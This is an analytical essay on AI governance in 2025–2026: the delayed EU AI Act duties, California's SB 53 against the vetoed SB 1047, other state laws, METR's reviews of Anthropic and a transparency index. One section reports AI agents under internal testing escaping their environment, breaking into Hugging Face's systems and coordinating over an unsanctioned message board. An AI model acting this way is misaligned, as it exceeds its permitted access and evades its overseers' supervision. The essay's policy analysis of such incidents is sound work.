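The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, which also contains the disputed changes to the GDPR. The AI changes moved faster than the GDPR ones. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament approved them in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. They took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline.

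| Duties | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking by generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking by newer generative systems | 2 August 2026 | No change |

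The European Parliament and Council also simplified several duties. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, can use a shorter form for technical documentation. Companies must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it. Most AI in machinery now falls under machinery law, which the Commission must update with equivalent safety requirements. Fewer product components count as safety-related, which reduces the number of high-risk products.

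A provider that decides its listed system isn't high-risk must still enter it in a public EU database, but no longer has to include a summary of its reasons. This small change reduces transparency because journalists and applicants, unlike authorities, can't ask for the provider's full assessment.

Other amendments strengthen the Act. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The AI Office, part of the Commission, gained powers to inspect premises and impose fines over certain systems, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. Employers can now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check high-risk software for bias, provided this is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. This could reduce the missing-data problem that weakened New York's audits, although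 the amendments don't require employers to run such checks.

According to the preamble, the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, and neither were many of the national authorities that would enforce the Act. This is a strong reason for postponement, because without the standards, a hybrid law gives companies only vague requirements to follow. The Commission had originally proposed tying the start to the availability of standards and other guidance, but legislators chose fixed dates. If the standards are late again, companies will have to interpret "sufficiently transparent" themselves unless there is another delay.

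Worries about cost and competitiveness probably explain the simplifications better than the late standards do, and they made a delay easier to agree on. The duty on staff knowledge already applied and needed no standard, and the preamble justifies weakening it by the burden on smaller companies. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, gives a more political account in *EU AI Act implementation*, written for the AI research project ALFIE. Large technology companies lobbied for more time and simpler rules, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that too much regulation was holding back AI in industry. Some civil society groups saw the result as a retreat from rights they had worked hard to win.

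Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the reform from the other direction. She thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only buy the EU time. She is largely right about the duties on CV software, because Articles 12, 13 and 14 keep their open-ended wording. But "cosmetic" seems too strong a criticism of the new ban, the AI Office's powers or the changes for machinery.

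The delay also has lasting effects, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but there is no such deadline for systems sold to private employers. A provider that starts selling its CV software in the EU in November 2027 can go on selling the same design to private employers indefinitely without meeting Articles 12 to 14. The exemption may even affect the right to an explanation under Article 86. Legislators didn't postpone that article, so on paper it has applied since August 2026. But read literally, the exemption covers the whole Act apart from its bans, so an employer could argue that an applicant has no right to an explanation if the software was on sale before December 2027.

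## California's SB 53 and other laws that make developers publish their safety rules

The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the technical standards behind them weren't ready. California avoided this problem by letting companies write the detail themselves. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The governor announced the signing on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and the Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Several developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but SB 53 made this compulsory and let the state punish a company that ignores its own framework. Because each company still decides what to promise in its framework, the Act is a fairly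 pure case of management-based regulation.

### Who must publish, and what

The Act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any used in later fine-tuning. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that number in about 29 days. A company that trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

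| Duty | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it yearly | No | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Send the state summaries of risks from models used internally | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
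| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects model weights, and how it manages risks from its internal use of a model. The Act defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

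The Act is much vaguer about what companies must do to reduce these risks. The framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten subjects. One is the use of third parties to assess models, but a developer that rarely used them could probably comply by saying so. The Act also does not set a level of risk above which a company must not release a model.

The model report contains basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer also includes summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put this in the *system card*, the technical document that most leading developers already publish with a new model. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version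 for five years.

### When a company's promise binds it

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing "to comply with its own frontier AI framework". In 2025, Google deleted its promise not to build weapons, and the only consequence was bad publicity. If a company broke a similar promise in its SB 53 safety framework, California's attorney general could sue it. The company could still change the promise first without asking anyone, but it would have to publish the new version and its justification within 30 days.

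The weakness of this design is that a precise promise exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if its model scores above 60 percent on a test of hacking ability, and another promises to take "appropriate measures" if its model poses a significant risk. Both models score 61 percent, and both companies continue training. The attorney general has an easy case against the first company and a difficult one against the second, although the second may have been no more careful. A lawyer would probably advise either company to use the vaguer wording.

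An early dispute concerned the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cyber capability, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI told Fortune that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but it's unclear whether a California judge would treat a safety framework the same way. A judge would decide the question only if the attorney general sued.

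Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the binding document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A reasonable justification is that a company might otherwise drop any promise that went beyond the legal minimum. But the state may not be able to enforce the document that journalists and researchers discuss most.

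The Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk would also cover statements outside the documents that the Act requires, such as a voluntary risk report or a blog post. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

A fine of $1 million is unlikely to deter the largest developers. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. A public finding that it broke its own safety rules might harm it more, particularly with business customers and investors.

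### Who can speak up

Penalties matter only if someone outside the company learns of a violation. SB 53 therefore bars developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

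But these protections apply only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role is not in the group. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a breach of SB 53, but it may not protect her if she reports a practice that she thinks is dangerous but that breaks no law. This could easily happen because companies write so many of the rules.

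California keeps most of what it receives confidential. Incident reports, employees' reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which collects the incident reports, must publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, but until then the public can't tell how many incidents developers have reported.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

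A year before Newsom signed SB 53, he vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin (2025) describes as a stricter version of the same law. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care that those models did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. It would also have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

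A company that wrote a weak safety plan and followed it fully would probably comply with SB 53, but it could have violated SB 1047, because a court could have found that reasonable care required more. SB 1047's reasonable-care duty was vague, but a company couldn't have weakened it by rewriting its own safety plan.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 targeted models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security. Eight of California's members of Congress had also intervened against the bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener adopted their "trust, but verify" approach for SB 53, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom's first objection applies almost equally to SB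 53, which also selects models by computing power, but the problem is less serious there because a law that demands mostly documents puts little burden on the developer of a harmless model.

Schuett and colleagues recommended binding principles for frontier developers, with close oversight. SB 1047 was closer to this approach than SB 53, which has fairly exact rules about documents but leaves the substance to the companies. However, SB 1047 would have relied on courts to decide what reasonable care meant for a technology that few judges understand, possibly only after something had gone badly wrong.

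### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face incident itself. According to Pho, California said that incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

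The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and comparing them with what happened makes the state's position easier to understand:

| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | How the Hugging Face case compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Actual harm from a catastrophic risk | Nothing on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
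| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The first three definitions are easy to apply, but they cover only incidents that have already caused harm, so a law meant to warn officials about catastrophic risks leaves out most near misses. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of near misses because these are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

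The fourth definition doesn't require anyone to get hurt, but someone has to decide whether the model was deceptive, whether the test was designed to provoke the behaviour, and whether the risk materially increased. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter asking ministers whether Britain's own reporting requirements were adequate, a House of Commons committee said the agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Using a hidden channel looks a lot like evading supervision, but a lawyer could argue that it isn't deception. The developer makes these judgments first, when it decides whether to file a report.

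SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under that bill, OpenAI could have disputed that the risk had demonstrably increased, but its duty to report wouldn't have depended on anyone being injured. Wiener told Pho's newspaper, Mission Local, that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

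In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It wants the Act to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The second change would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face incident. It might not cover an agent that sabotaged another company's systems without reading anything confidential, or one that took over part of its own developer's network. If "could" includes every model capable of such conduct, developers might also have to report models that had done nothing wrong.

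A better threshold might be an event that the developer can observe, such as a model gaining access to any computer system without permission. This would be as precise as a rule about deaths but would apply much earlier. It would also produce many trivial reports, because agents that do millions of tasks will sometimes open a file they shouldn't. Legislators could therefore ask for a one-line notice of each event and a full report only of serious ones. California's officials would then see any rise in minor incidents before one of them did real damage.

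OpenAI's disclosure let outsiders learn something from the incident, and METR, the non-profit evaluator, published a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour. But the public found out about the incident because OpenAI chose to disclose it. A company that wanted to hide such an incident could have kept quiet without breaking SB 53's reporting rule.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's regular risk reports are the most detailed disclosures for which outside reviews have been published. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it hadn't noticed at the time an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop people getting help with chemical and biological weapons.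 Companies rarely volunteer such mistakes, so the reports are more than publicity.

Published safety reports still benefit from outside expert review. In May, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's previous report on whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how poorly people answer such surveys. A member of the public could have spotted the small sample, but would have been less likely to know about that research.

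Anthropic gave METR much more access for its next assessment, providing training metrics, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers between August and October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what this revealed about the August report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company added that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Both versions were literally true, but a reader of the public one might have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

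SB 53 probably wouldn't catch an understatement like this, because it has a defence for reasonable statements made in good faith. METR could catch it because it was able to compare the two versions.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's own policy. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days after the review, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models,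 and did not accept that current models had been enough. The timing suggests that the review had some influence, though Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had legal reasons to disclose risks.

METR's main estimate is quite uncertain. Most of its team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one wouldn't have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, while other assumptions that mostly fitted the data about as well gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's confidence therefore rested partly on other evidence, most of which readers can't see. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found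 most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help its rivals speed up their own work.

This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because if faster AI progress is dangerous, publishing ways to achieve it would be dangerous too. But the same information is worth a lot of money to Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular redaction. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a British parliamentary committee dated 4 December, White (2026) accepted on the company's behalf that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Anthropic refused to give the committee the full version of the report. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day, asking to see it in confidence by 11 December.

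Byrne's proposal resembles the EU top court's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which requires a company that claims trade secrecy to show the secret to an authority or a court. The stated reason for the redactions is much weaker when the material would go to a committee that promises to keep it confidential, unless Anthropic expects a leak. But Byrne could only request the material, and SB 53 gives California's officials no routine right to see such material either.

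The terms of these reviews also depend on the company. Anthropic could veto publication of another review, which covered the section on misaligned models, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing scrutiny that it could have declined.

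### New York, Illinois and the EU

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and two have largely followed it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A shorter deadline helps officials respond, but only to incidents that meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

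Illinois's SB 315 is the more important addition. It also takes effect in 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to get an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a first among the states. An annual auditor is more likely than an occasional reviewer to notice that a company has quietly stopped following a procedure. But Illinois could repeat the problems of New York City's hiring audits, where the city let auditors choose their evidence and some clients never published the results. And if an Illinois auditor only checks whether a company follows its own framework, companies with weaker frameworks will pass more easily.

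The EU has gone furthest in enabling a regulator to check developers' compliance. The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with heavier ones for the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. More than two dozen companies signed it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

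Like SB 53, the code's safety chapter requires a framework and a report on each model. Signatories send both documents to the Commission's AI Office, and publish only summaries, where these are needed to reduce risks. They must also generally use independent outside evaluators, whereas California only asks companies to describe their use of them. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two to 15 days depending on severity, with the shortest for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one was injured. The Hugging Face incident would probably have qualified, although OpenAI might have disputed whether the duty covered a model still in testing.

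Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from providers, test their models and order them to reduce risks. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is up to $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. These powers have been in force for only four months, which is too short to judge how well they work. The Commission took almost two years to fine the social network X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act.

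### Whether companies disclose more than before

The best-known attempt to measure developers' transparency is the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company built a model (the data, labour and computing power), what the model can do, and how people use it.

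| Edition | Developers | Average score | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | They searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Developers submitted reports, often with new information |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 | Some developers submitted reports, and the researchers searched for the rest |

The averages rose sharply and then fell most of the way back, but the editions differ too much for these changes to show a simple trend in transparency. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to fill in a report, and companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators each. Much of that year's rise was therefore real, although companies were responding to the researchers' request and no law required the disclosures. In 2025 the researchers made the indicators more demanding and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI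 for the first time. If a company satisfied 50 indicators in 2024, and the researchers then replaced 15 of those with harder ones that it didn't meet, its score would fall to 35 even though it had withdrawn no information.

The method probably doesn't fully explain the fall in 2025, because several companies that took part in earlier editions did disclose less about their newest models, particularly about training data and computing power. The differences between companies are easier to interpret, since each edition applies the same indicators to all of them. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM overcame most of the obstacles to disclosure, perhaps because its business customers want documentation and it has less frontier technology to keep secret.

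The 2025 edition came out a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show the law's results and is at best a rough baseline for measuring them. Most of the index covers things SB 53 doesn't regulate, such as where a company got its training data, so a developer could comply fully and still score badly. A fair test of the law would compare the same companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments from before and after January 2026 to see whether their promises became more or less specific.

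### Trusting companies and verifying what they claim

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes the case for California's approach. It argues that legislators who act too early may write bad policies into law, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose what they do. Officials can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better laws.

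One objection to these laws is that companies write their own rules. A developer competing for customers and investors has an incentive to choose thresholds it expects to meet. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill, which lost provisions on safety and liability. Fixed state rules might not have worked better, because Anthropic found some of its own numerical tests out of date within a year or two, and a legislature would have taken longer to replace them.

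The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim, which seems to overstate their powers. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and reviews those about incidents, and the attorney general can sue. But the Act doesn't let either of them test a model, inspect a company or send in an auditor. The most revealing information in 2026 came out because OpenAI chose to disclose the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic chose to give METR access, though the law required neither.

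The Carnegie paper calls for California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The AI Office's powers and the Illinois audits are two ways to do this without the state having to write detailed safety rules. A duty of reasonable care like the one in SB 1047 would address the separate problem of companies that publish weak frameworks and follow them.

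All of these would need people who understand frontier models. Few people do, and the state will have to compete for them with the companies they would inspect. After finishing work on the Carnegie report, one author joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI.
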